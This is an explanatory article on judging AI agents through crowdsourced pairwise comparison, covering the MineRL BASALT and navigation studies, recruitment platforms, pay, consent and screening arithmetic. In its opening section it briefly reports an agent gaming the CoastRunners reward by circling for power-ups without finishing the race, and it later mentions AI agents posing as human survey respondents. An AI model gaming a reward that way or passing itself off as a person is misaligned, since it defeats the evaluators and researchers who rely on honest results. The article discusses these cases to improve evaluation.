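# Judging AI agents by crowdsourced pairwise comparison: recruiting and screening judges, designing the comparison, and testing the result

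## What a pairwise comparison of AI agents measures

Pairwise comparison measures qualities that have no natural unit. A person, called the judge, looks at two items and says which has more of the quality. Other judges do the same with other pairs, and a researcher uses all the choices to draw a conclusion about the items. Psychologists have used this method for about a century, and researchers now use it on AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions to complete a task, in a game, on a computer or in code. The output is whatever the judge sees of an agent's work, which may be a video, a log of actions or the finished product. Many judges are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform.

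### Why people have to decide

Many agent tasks can be scored without a judge. A chess program wins or loses, and a bug fix passes or fails the project's tests. But in one Minecraft competition, agents had to build a new house "in the style of the village", in an appropriate place, without harming the village. A programmer could count the blocks that the agent placed, or check for four walls and a door, but nobody knows how to write a check for "in the style of the village". Measuring resemblance to an existing house would not work, because the organisers told entrants that they preferred slight deviations to an exact copy.

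A rough substitute score can be worse than none, because an agent that learns from it will exploit whatever it leaves out. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners and raised its score by circling forever to collect power-ups, without ever finishing the race. The paper calls human evaluation an "unavoidable evil", since any other metric would probably need a formal specification, which these tasks lack.

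Data analysis is also hard to score automatically, because two analyses of one dataset can both reach sound conclusions and still differ widely in clarity, charts and usefulness (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *DSArena*). Even when an automatic score exists, it can miss differences that matter to people. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built browser games from written specifications, and tests checked whether the code did what the specification required. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on those tests, but when people played the games, GPT-6 Astra's preference score was more than twice Kimi K3's.

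### Two cases: Minecraft tasks and game navigation

The village house task comes from MineRL BASALT, a competition that ran in 2021 and 2022. Entrants built agents for four Minecraft tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen, and build the house. Shah and colleagues started the competition to encourage methods that train agents from human feedback instead of a programmed reward. In 2021, a small pool of contractors compared videos of the agents. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition, in which 65 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers made the comparisons and their choices decided the main prizes. These judges saw the teams' agents, two expert human players, a simple imitation baseline, and an agent that acted at random.

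The other case concerns how an agent moves. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) asked 60 company employees to compare short videos of a character crossing a game map to a target, controlled by either a person or one of two agents. The researchers wanted to check an automatic judge of human-likeness against human verdicts. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the human-versus-agent comparisons with Mechanical Turk workers and added a third agent, designed to move more like a person by penalising wall collisions and sudden camera swings. Their interest was in game design, where convincing computer-controlled characters help keep players immersed.

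### From an attempt to a click

In the village house task, the organisers run each agent for twelve minutes in a Minecraft world generated from a fixed seed, a number that determines the terrain, so every agent faces the same village. The agent's full sequence of observations and actions is its trajectory, and the video is a recording of the screen. Software then selects two agents and one seed and places the two videos side by side. The judge, who has read the task description, watches both and answers that the left player did better, the right player did better, or neither did (a draw). A question that allows only "A" or "B" is called a forced choice. The judge also types a reason and answers some narrower questions about the two players.

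*BEDD*, the public dataset described by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, contains 3,049 judgments from the 2022 comparisons. Each judgment includes the names of the two agents, their two videos, the judge's answer, the reason for it and the answers to the narrower questions. An agent's win rate is the share of the judgments involving it in which the judge chose its output.

The judge compares two videos, from which the researcher can draw conclusions about the two agents only if the recorded attempts are typical of what each agent does. One seed is weak evidence that they are, and the 2022 organisers used ten seeds.

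Other studies change the middle steps of this process. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes the task, two anonymous agents carry it out at the same time on identical virtual computers, and the judge watches replays of both. Bai and colleagues have judges play the two games instead of watching video.

### Why a choice and not a score

Asking judges to choose between two outputs avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, though a mark out of ten would seem more informative. Suppose one judge gives two videos 8 and 6, and another gives the same videos 5 and 3. They agree about which is better and by how much, yet the harsh judge's favourite scores below the lenient judge's reject. If the lenient judge happens to see more of agent A's videos, A's average rises for a reason that has nothing to do with A. In a pairwise comparison, the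 same judge sees both outputs, so the judge's severity applies to both.

The case against scores is weaker when somebody can write down what each level means. Bai and colleagues used both scores and pairwise comparisons in a part of their evaluation where an AI model did the judging. They treated the look of a 3D world as a holistic quality, "easier to compare than to rate", and had the model compare recordings in pairs. Whether the controls respond clearly is a more local matter, so the model rated one moment at a time against written descriptions of five levels.

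A pairwise comparison does not measure agents against an absolute standard. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to review coding agents, notes that its side-by-side scores measure the gap between two agents, so two agents that fail in the same way tie. Likewise, the better of two bad agents wins. The winning team in BASALT 2022 scored 0.73 on the competition's scale, well ahead of the second team's 0.13, but the two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43. Without the humans in the comparison, the ranking would not have shown how poor the best agent was.

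Another remedy is to also ask judges to assess each agent on its own. Wang and colleagues asked judges which agent was better and whether each had completed the task correctly, and the top-ranked agent had done so only 52% of the time. Bai and colleagues offered "both bad" as an answer but counted it as half a win for each side, the same as a tie, so their ranking didn't reflect that judges had found both agents bad.

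The idea that pairwise choices can yield a scale goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. He proposed in 1927 that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, so the share of choices for A over B shows how far apart the two are on that scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula, now common on agent leaderboards, in which each item has a positive strength and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) credits the formula to Ernst Zermelo's earlier work on chess tournaments.

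### Better, preferred or more human

Researchers put three different questions to judges, and readers of the results easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Asking judges "Which agent did the task better?" gives them a standard to judge by. In BASALT, the task description sets that standard, and judges are supposed to set aside their own preferences, such as a liking for tall houses.

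The question "Which do you prefer?" lets judges choose their own standard. Users of DSArena bring their own data and problem, then vote for the analysis they would rather have. The reason they give most often is that it was more complete, but a more complete analysis may or may not be correct. Preference and correctness still overlap a good deal. Wang and colleagues found that correctness was the main driver of preference for computer-use agents, but that users also favoured agents that interacted well with them or corrected their own mistakes, even when both agents had completed about the same amount of the task.

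Judges may answer "Which looks more human?" differently from "Which is better?" Milani and colleagues trained all three of their navigation agents until they reached the target in about the same time, around twelve seconds, so that skill could not explain the verdicts. Judges still distinguished two of the agents from a human player far more often than chance, but could not distinguish the third. The 2022 BASALT judges said which player was better and which was more human-like for the same videos, so their dataset can be used to measure how much the answers differ.

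The question about humans can ask judges either to identify the human or to say which video seems more humanlike. Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to *be* human, which has a correct answer when one of the videos shows a human. Milani and colleagues asked which video showed navigation more like a human's in the real world, because they wanted convincing characters and did not aim to deceive players about who was in control. Their question has no correct answer in the same sense, since a judge may sincerely find that the agent moved more like a person, but their analysis still counted a judge as accurate only for choosing the human's video. When both videos show agents, as in part of the 2021 study, there is no human to identify. The automatic judges of Devlin and colleagues also agreed poorly with people on those pairs.

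An agent's average win rate against all opponents does not show how often judges find it more human-like than a human. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), judges picked the more human-like of two videos. Human players won 74% of their comparisons and the best agent won 71%. The paper concludes from this that the agent can convincingly fool people, but the 71% is an average over all opponents, including an agent that won only 14% of the time.

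### Reliability, validity and chance

Judgments are reliable if repeating them would give the same results, and valid if they measure what the study says they measure. To check reliability, Wang and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 recorded attempts and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, which is fairly good.

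Agreement between judges cannot establish validity. If every judge favours the longer of two reports, they will agree perfectly, but a study that presents their votes as a measure of accuracy will be wrong. Shah and colleagues saw this risk in BASALT, where judges might give weight to unimportant features. They did not think it a major problem for a competition, since entrants should be aiming to win the judges' votes anyway, but said a real application would need evidence that the judges' verdicts reflect real value. That seems right. A contest can define the winner as whichever agent the judges prefer, but its leaderboard alone cannot show that one agent is better than another at building houses.

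An agent can also win a majority of judgments by chance. Suppose ten judges each compare agents A and B once, and eight choose A. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real difference between the agents, so each judgment is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 112 of these have at least eight heads or at least eight tails, so the p-value is about 0.11. Most researchers reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would not yet call A the winner. If 16 of 20 judges chose A, which is also 80%, the p-value would be about 0.012.

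A p-value of 0.012 does not mean that the agents have a 1.2% chance of being equal, and it does not measure the size of the difference between them. The calculation also assumes that the judgments are independent, which fails when one judge supplies many of them. A small p-value does not show that the comparison is valid either, because twenty judges who all misread the question in the same way will produce a very small one.

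### How widely researchers now use the method

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply pairwise judgment to most kinds of agent work. Wang and colleagues analysed 2,201 votes on 12 computer-use agents. Of their 1,058 judges, 821 came from Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid participants, and the rest were members of the public. Sun and colleagues gathered 2,038 votes from 779 users on data analyses over four months. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons of websites built by agents, each made by the user who had written the request. For *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators ran more than 600 paired trials of seven robot-control systems without knowing which system was which. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), 59 people from Prolific made 246 comparisons of teaching videos by AI agents.

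Arena, whose Chatbot Arena leaderboard made pairwise voting on chatbots popular, does not use pairwise votes for its general agent leaderboard. It assigns models to users' sessions at random and measures success in each session separately, by whether the user approved the result, praised it or complained, and by how the agent recovered from errors. A plausible reason is that a pairwise vote on agents needs two complete runs of the same job and a person willing to inspect both, and Arena's users set its agents about 160,000 tasks in a single week. The company itself says only that it wants an evaluation that scales with usage. It still collects pairwise votes for websites, and the 6,858 comparisons in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* come from its platform.

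## Where to recruit judges

The judges in BASALT 2022 and in Milani and colleagues' navigation study came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon permanently closed the platform on 30 September 2026, according to the notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) on its website. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for labelling data, so new studies have to recruit judges elsewhere. Mechanical Turk still matters for reading older results, though, and much of the research on the quality of online participants compares other platforms with it.

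### Platforms that researchers use directly

Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 as a marketplace for small tasks, many of which paid a few cents. Amazon claimed in its documentation to have more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the company never said how many were still active. Some workers lived on their earnings from the platform. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to it full time in 2015, when an illness made it necessary to work from home.

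Prolific is now the usual replacement in studies of AI agents. Its chief executive, Bradley (2026), says in *The AI agent debate in online research* that the pool has more than 200,000 people and that the company verifies their identities. Researchers can filter participants by background at no extra charge. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 people from Prolific compared pairs of AI-made interfaces. All were native English speakers in the United States who had a degree and a job and regularly used chatbots. Such judges are more like the product's likely users than like the public.

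Researchers who want judges to represent the public can set quotas instead. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people from Prolific in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, to see whether different groups preferred different chatbots. Quotas control only the characteristics chosen in advance. People on Prolific may still differ from the public in how they feel about AI, as the title of *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* suggests, and this could affect how they judge an agent.

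CloudResearch runs a similar platform called Connect, which opened in 2022. CloudResearch describes its participants as adults in the United States who take on online projects for extra money, and says it tests them for honesty and attention when they sign up. It also says a study of 500 people usually finishes within two hours.

The table gives current terms from Prolific's *What is your pricing?* and from CloudResearch, with Mechanical Turk's old terms for comparison.

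| | Mechanical Turk (closed) | Prolific | Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | over 500,000 registered, 190 countries | over 200,000 | tens of thousands, US only |
| Minimum pay | $0.01 per task | $8 an hour | $7.50 an hour |
| Pay the company suggests | little guidance | at least $12 an hour | $7.50 to $10 an hour for simple surveys |
| Fee on top of pay | 20%, plus charges for some filters | 33.3% for universities and non-profits, 42.9% for companies | 25% for universities and non-profits, 40% for others |

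A university that pays judges $12 an hour therefore spends $16 an hour on Prolific and $15 on Connect. Both platforms suit comparisons that an ordinary attentive person can make after reading a page of instructions, such as judging which of two game characters moves more like a human.

### Panels, contractors, experts and volunteers

A marketplace panel is a company that pools respondents from many suppliers. CloudResearch sells access to one, Prime Panels, which reaches tens of millions of people a year. The suppliers decide how to pay participants, so a researcher may not know what a judge earned. Such panels are useful for reaching rare groups or matching a national population. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares nine sources with a total of 13,053 participants. Samples with demographic quotas represented the population better, but their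 participants often answered with less care. For most comparisons of agents, careful judges matter more than a nationally representative sample.

Contractors are people the researchers hire directly, as the BASALT organisers did in 2021. *Tendem* (2026), a system that combines AI with human freelancers, recruited quality reviewers through its team's professional network, required them to pass an entrance exam and paid them by the hour. Researchers can train contractors, ask them about odd answers and correct misunderstandings on the first day. But a handful of people then supply all the judgments, so their shared tastes can shape the result. The 60 company employees who judged the 2021 navigation videos were a larger pool, though colleagues are not a random sample of game players.

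Experts are necessary when a layperson cannot tell what a good output looks like, although even experts may not judge well. For *Timeline-Bench* (2026), 43 professional video editors compared agents' edits with a human editor's version. Three editors judged each of the 863 pairs, or about 60 judgments per editor. Office work takes longer to assess. In *GDPval* (2025), people from the relevant occupation compared documents and other work products, and each comparison took over an hour on average. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), engineers received two hours of training and then took 68 minutes per case to compare plans and code for testing agents. At that rate, one engineer would need about 45 hours to judge all 40 cases once, and more than half a year of full-time work to make a thousand judgments.

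Volunteers on public voting sites are unpaid and often bring a real problem that they want solved. They also arrive at their own pace, and DSArena's users cast fewer than three votes each in four months. The researcher learns little about who they are and cannot recruit more of a particular kind, which may be why Computer Agent Arena drew most of its judges from Prolific. A voting site suits an ongoing leaderboard meant to reflect its users' preferences, but is poorly suited to a controlled experiment because the users choose the tasks.

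### Which platforms give usable answers

Gordon and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison of platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their preregistered study recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. Some platforms were marketplaces, some were direct panels, which recruit and manage their own participants, and some were hybrids of the two. The study measured seven aspects of how people answered and separately checked for AI agents posing as people. Direct panels did best on nearly every measure, followed by hybrids and then marketplaces. The type of platform affected data quality several times more than AI agents did. The study found AI agents almost only on Mechanical Turk, though *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates of failure on tests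 meant to detect AI.

Prolific, itself a direct panel, paid for this study. Two of the authors work there and a third used to advise the company, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that nobody outside Prolific can check the tool that detected the AI agents, because the company has not released it. Gordon replies that the tool correctly classified all 249 surveys in a trial, 125 completed by chatbots and 124 by people. Prolific ran that trial itself, so accepting the low rate of AI agents still requires trusting the company. Westwood's objection weakens the ranking of platforms by human quality less, because the ranking does not depend on the tool, but Prolific's financial interest bears on both findings.

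That interest is a good reason to worry, because earlier studies sponsored by these companies each favoured the sponsor. Two comparisons funded by Prolific found Prolific superior, and one sponsored by CloudResearch found better data on Mechanical Turk when researchers used CloudResearch's filters. CloudResearch complained that one Prolific-funded team had switched those filters off before collecting data.

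The strongest evidence from researchers without such ties is about Mechanical Turk. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so answers to the two should be negatively correlated across a sample. Answers were clearly negatively correlated for 21 of the 27 pairs among 100 people on Connect, and for 23 among 100 people on Prolific. Among 400 people on Mechanical Turk, answers were positively correlated for 26 of the 27 pairs, evidently because many workers gave much the same answer to everything.

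Kay then screened the sample in the usual ways. Removing everyone who answered too fast, repeated one answer through half the survey or failed attention checks removed 47% of the sample, but 18 pairs were still positively correlated. Kay also recruited a new sample of 600 workers with over 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Before screening, again 26 pairs were positively correlated. Screening removed 61% of these workers and left seven positive pairs. Only one pair, about being a Democrat or a Republican, had become clearly negative, as it should be.

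This kind of carelessness has a different effect in a pairwise comparison, where it pulls every win rate towards 50%. If software places each agent on the left half the time, a judge who always clicks "left" will choose each agent about equally often. Suppose agent A wins 70% of attentive judgments, and 40% of all judgments come from people clicking without looking. A's observed win rate is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. Careless judges therefore mostly hide real differences rather than create false ones. The BASALT workers of 2022 placed two human experts far above every agent, a gap that random clicking could not have produced. A small gap between two agents in the same ranking is harder to interpret, since careless judges may have shrunk it.

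*Caution when Crowdsourcing* (OConnell, Bautista and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Prolific has problems too. It reanalyzed a survey about a fictitious dating app that ran on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in April 2022 without any quality filter. It excluded people who were outside the age range of 18 to 25, admitted to not taking the survey seriously, wrote senseless or copied answers, rated the same image differently the second time, or gave an impossible height or weight. This left 35 of 354 participants from Mechanical Turk (9.89%) and 153 of 345 from Prolific (44.35%, though the abstract gives 43.34%).

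Both percentages count as failures some people who may have been careful. The age rule alone removed 125 of the Mechanical Turk workers. This reflects badly on the platform, since the researchers had paid extra for people aged 18 to 25, but it does not show that those workers were inattentive. Among those of the right age, about 15% passed. On Prolific, 76 people failed the check on repeated images, which asked them to rate a body's weight as high or low. A careful person can give different answers to the same borderline picture, just as a careful judge can when two agents are nearly equal, so the share of careful people on Prolific was probably higher than 44%.

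A health survey also got mostly poor responses from Mechanical Turk. In *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys*, researchers applied up to 20 checks to 2,315 completed responses and accepted 70.5% of those from SurveyMonkey, 61.8% from Qualtrics and 10.2% from Mechanical Turk. SurveyMonkey's lead is doubtful because its version had no open-ended questions, which were among the best ways to catch bad answers.

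### How much is the researcher's own fault

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms*, object to this way of grading platforms. They were responding to an often-repeated 2022 study that accepted only 14 of 529 Mechanical Turk respondents (2.6%) as valid. Most of the 529 never did the task, because they were ineligible, failed a quiz on the consent form or dropped out. The rest faced up to 50 minutes of questions, including two that asked for ten sentences each, for about $6 by Cuskley and Sulik's estimate. Bored and underpaid people rush, and the researchers had chosen both the length and the pay. Cuskley and Sulik recommend sessions of 5 to 15 minutes, and about 20 at most, and themselves pay at least $12 an hour. They also pilot the task on the platform they will use and invite back people who did well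 before.

Their argument explains that one poor figure better than it explains the differences between platforms. Kay's participants all received $1.15 for the same questionnaire, which took under nine minutes at the stated rate of $8 an hour, so neither length nor pay can account for the gap between groups. Low pay doesn't explain the health survey's poor results either, since its target pay on Mechanical Turk was about $10 an hour.

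But Cuskley and Sulik don't claim that Mechanical Turk supplies good participants on its own. They compare it to the classified pages of a newspaper, and say that a high approval rate guarantees little. The two sides mostly disagree about who should do the vetting. A researcher who chooses a direct panel pays for some of that vetting, but still has to write a task that people can do well. The advice on length constrains studies that use long agent videos. Ten pairs of twelve-second navigation clips fit easily into a quarter of an hour, but a judge who watches two twelve-minute Minecraft videos one after the other needs 24 minutes for a single pair, which exceeds the 20-minute maximum.

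### What a usable judgment costs

The relevant price is the cost per usable judgment, meaning one that remains after the study's exclusions. It equals the full price of recruiting one judge, divided by the number of judgments each judge gives and by the share of judges the researcher keeps.

A platform that charges less per judge can cost more per usable judgment if fewer of its judges pass the checks. Suppose a university needs 1,000 usable judgments and each judge compares ten pairs in 15 minutes, so it needs 100 usable judges. On a direct panel, it pays each judge $3 ($12 an hour) plus a one-third fee, for a total of $4. If 80% of judges pass its checks, it must recruit 125 for $500, or 50 cents per usable judgment. A marketplace charges $2 per judge, including fees, but only 20% pass, so the university must recruit 500 for $1,000, or $1 per usable judgment. The marketplace would match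 the panel's cost if 40% of its judges passed.

Real studies have found larger gaps. OConnell and colleagues spent $1,155 on Mechanical Turk, or $33 for each usable participant, and $979 on Prolific, or $6.40 each. Bradley quotes a wider gap from the study by Gordon and colleagues, with each good respondent costing $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces at a quality threshold of 90%. Those figures come from the head of a company that sells a direct panel. Stricter checks raise the cost per usable participant on every platform, and most on the worst one. A pilot with a few dozen people will show what share passes a study's own checks, which is a better basis for a budget than a published average.

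The calculation counts careless judges as usable if the checks miss them, which makes a bad platform look cheaper than it is.

### Pay, consent and rejected work

Platforms set a minimum wage for judges, but whether judges receive it depends on the researcher's estimate of how long the task takes. Prolific checks the hourly rate against the median time participants actually spend, according to its *Underpaying studies*. A researcher who budgets ten minutes for a pair of twelve-minute videos will underpay every judge who watches both to the end. Timing a few pilot judges avoids this.

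People disagree about fair pay partly because they disagree about whether the work is leisure or a livelihood. CloudResearch says that most participants treat surveys as paid leisure, and defends $7.50 an hour as a reasonable floor. Kauffman, who depended on Mechanical Turk for a living, had no meaningful choice about accepting low pay. Kay cites a 2016 survey in which 52% of the platform's workers said they made less than $5 an hour. Researchers cannot tell which judges depend on the income, so it seems right to set pay for those who do.

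Bonuses can reward effort. The health survey on Mechanical Turk paid 5 cents for the screening questions and $1.45 more for attentive completion. Prolific charges its fee on bonuses too, and tells researchers not to use them to bring pay up to the minimum wage. In a pairwise study, a bonus for agreeing with the majority gives judges a reason to guess what others will say and hide unusual opinions. *Timeline-Bench* paid its editors the same hourly rate whatever they answered.

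University researchers usually need approval from an ethics board before they recruit anyone, and judges must read a consent form describing the study and agree to take part. Many won't read the form closely. In the study that Cuskley and Sulik criticised, 40% of eligible people failed the quiz on the consent form, and failure rates in face-to-face research range from about 25% to 45%. A short form is more likely to inform people than a long one. It should state how long the study really takes and what it pays, and warn of anything unpleasant in the videos. If the researchers plan to release the judges' written reasons, as the BASALT team did, the form should say so. Connect requires researchers to disclose sensitive material and any software that participants must download, and forbids turning people away for their demographics without paying them for their time.

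Rejecting a judge's work does more harm than withholding a dollar or two. On Mechanical Turk, it also lowered the worker's approval rate, which other researchers used as a filter. One rejection in 20 completed tasks lowered the rate to 95%, which was too low for Kay's filter, a common one that admitted only people above 95%. Newcomers were harmed most because they had few approved tasks to offset a rejection.

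Researchers seem to have responded by approving nearly everything. Kay found more careless answers among workers with high approval rates than in the open sample, and suspects that many of them answer carelessly all the time without anyone rejecting their work. This leniency protects workers, but it also makes the approval rate nearly useless to the next researcher.

Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by paying judges but leaving their doubtful judgments out of the results. Cuskley and Sulik point out that attentive people sometimes fail an attention check, so one failure is poor grounds for refusing to pay. Researchers can then reserve rejection for clear fraud, such as one person working through several accounts. The budget has to cover the judges whose answers are left out. In the example above, the university pays all 125 judges and uses the answers of 100.

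## Screening judges before and after they work

A screen is a rule for turning a judge away or leaving a judgment out of the results. Any screen admits some bad judges and excludes some good ones, and the number of people removed does not show how often either happened. Some bad judges click at random, some try but misunderstand the task, and some understand it but hurry. A rule that stops random clickers may not stop people who misunderstand the task.

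The harm done by judges who click at random and pass screening depends on what the study is trying to show. In most comparisons, they only hide a real difference. In the navigation study, however, an agent succeeds if judges cannot tell it from a human player, and random clicking makes that more likely. Milani and colleagues found that the median judge picked the human in five of six pairs against each of two agents, but in only three of six against the third. They screened the judges of all three agents the same way, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the third agent's success. If they had tested only that agent, readers could not have ruled out carelessness.

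### Platform qualifications

The easiest way to screen judges is to set entry requirements before anyone sees the task. For the navigation study, Milani and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers who were in the United States, were at least 18, spoke English, and had an approval rate above 98% and more than 500 approved tasks. They also blocked anyone from taking part twice. For BASALT 2022, Milani and colleagues required much more experience, with more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 99%. A worker with just over 10,000 accepted tasks could have had at most about 100 rejections.

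Such rules exclude new accounts and people whose work other researchers have often rejected, but they let through careless workers whose work nobody rejects. Kay's samples suggest that Mechanical Turk had many of these. The rules also exclude good judges who are new or work only occasionally. Completing 10,000 tasks at a minute each takes 167 hours, but that experience doesn't make someone more likely to recognise a well-built animal pen.

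Requiring an extensive work history also shrinks the pool of judges. BASALT's 65 judges made 47 judgments each on average, and about ten of them made more than 100. The most active judge made only about 10% of the judgments, but a few dozen near-professional crowd workers are still a narrow group.

### Tests of knowledge and understanding

BASALT workers also had to pass a questionnaire on basic Minecraft knowledge. This suits the competition's tasks because somebody who has never played may not be able to tell a natural cave from a hole that the agent dug, and the rules forbade digging down from the surface to find a cave. But an expert player who skipped the instructions could pass the questionnaire and then reward an agent for digging. Catching that person requires a comprehension check with questions about the instructions themselves, such as how many kinds of animal a pen may contain.

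The navigation study asked its judges how long the task would take and what counted as completing it, and also how familiar they were with third-person action games and with this game in particular. Milani and colleagues then set out to compare the judges' familiarity with their accuracy. This approach keeps inexperienced judges and tests whether inexperience affects their accuracy. It is better suited to judging what looks human, where a casual player's impression counts, than to judging whether a house matches its village.

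An interview is the most demanding version of this screen. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games made by coding agents, started with more than 1,000 volunteers. The team invited those with relevant gaming experience to an interview and a trial play session, and admitted people who could apply the scoring guide and support their scores with specific observations. Sixty-three people rated games. An interviewer can notice confusion that a multiple-choice quiz would not reveal, but will also turn away people who judge well but explain themselves badly. The 63 are probably more articulate about games than most players, so their scores may not reflect how most players would feel.

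### Training items

Training items are practice comparisons that judges complete before the real ones. They help people who misunderstand the task but would do it well once corrected. A quiz would reject these people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of chatbot responses by 3,603 people in five countries. Every judge first completed ten practice tasks with the same structure as the real ones and could ask questions about them. The researchers also tracked judges in groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could start the real work only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention checks and auditors had rated at least 85% of its sampled written reasons as medium or high quality.

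A group could pass the group rule even if many of its members clicked at random. Each attention check offered four responses, only one of them relevant, so a random clicker would pass a quarter of the time. If everybody else passed every check, a group with 20% random clickers could still reach 85%. The rule seems better suited to finding a problem with the instructions in one language than to finding individual cheats. To catch individuals, the researchers also removed anyone who failed two or more checks. But only 9.4% of the practice tasks were attention checks, so many clickers could have finished their practice before failing twice. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

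The researcher has to pay judges for the time they spend on ten practice tasks, and some capable people will leave before finishing them. Training can also teach judges the researcher's taste. If the researcher tells them after each practice pair which house was better, they may later agree with each other only for that reason. Zhang and colleagues told judges to rely on their own opinions, and their checks tested relevance and effort, not taste.

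### Attention checks

An attention check has an answer that any careful reader will get right. In one of the Community Alignment checks, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project. One response fit the request, and the other three were a recipe, a joke and a response about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The right answer doesn't depend on a judge's values or tastes, so the check doesn't penalize judges for unusual opinions.

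Judges can pass a two-option check by guessing. Someone who clicks at random passes one check half the time and passes *k* checks with probability 1/2^*k*, which is 25% for two checks, 12.5% for three and about 3% for five. Adding checks also screens out more of the good judges, who sometimes make mistakes. If a good judge passes each check 95% of the time, 90% of good judges pass two in a row but only 77% pass five.

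The results depend on which judges remain after screening. Suppose 40% of the people recruited click at random. After two checks, clickers still make up about 16% of the judges who pass, and after five, under 3%. But requiring judges to pass all five checks also removes nearly a quarter of the good ones. Allowing one miss in five would keep 98% of the good judges but admit 19% of the clickers.

This arithmetic assumes that bad judges answer attention checks at random, but many do not. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that most bogus respondents in online polls passed these checks, also called trap questions. A judge can look out for the obvious trick question and click carelessly through the rest.

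Workers who meet the entry requirements can still fail checks during the task. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) ran three pilots, then asked 124 people on Prolific to mark factual errors in short AI-written hotel highlights. All were native English speakers with approval rates above 90%. Each person worked through eight real examples and two attention checks, one of which described a fine view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% passed the checks, even though passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

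The 76% may have failed because of the task itself rather than a lack of effort. Workers had to search a long description for each claim, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when people could not find a fact quickly, they marked it as an error. Quality was worse in the group that received longer descriptions. Experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found that slightly over half contained no error. In an earlier study of the same kind of text, people only had to say whether a highlight contained an error, and 19 to 22 of the 30 judgments on each example remained after screening. The earlier study used one attention check instead of two, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a simpler question would have kept many of the judges from failing. Two language models passed the checks that most of the workers failed, so passing does not show that a person did the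 work.

The researchers had spent almost £800, and they used the poor annotations anyway because they could not make enough of their own. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments. That seems too broad a conclusion from one study, but it is a warning for anyone planning to show crowd workers long logs of an agent's actions. If most people fail a check in a pilot, it makes sense to suspect the task first.

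### Gold questions

A gold question is a real comparison with a known answer, mixed in among the others. It requires the same skill as the rest of the work, so unlike a trick question, it can also identify judges who pay attention but cannot tell good outputs from bad.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs for a dataset of AI-generated images. Prospective judges then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from those 600. The table gives the chance of passing under this rule and several others, assuming all the questions are equally hard.

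| Rule | Random clicker | Judge who is right 80% of the time | Judge who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 64% | 81% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% | 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 91% | over 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 63% | 96% |

The 16-of-20 rule rejects nearly everyone who clicks at random, but it also rejects 37% of judges whose true accuracy is exactly the required 80%. The artists agreed among themselves only about 80% of the time. If a typical artist also matches the agreed answer about 80% of the time, more than a third of the artists would fail their own test. Lowering the bar to 14 would admit 91% of judges with 80% accuracy and still reject 94% of people who click at random.

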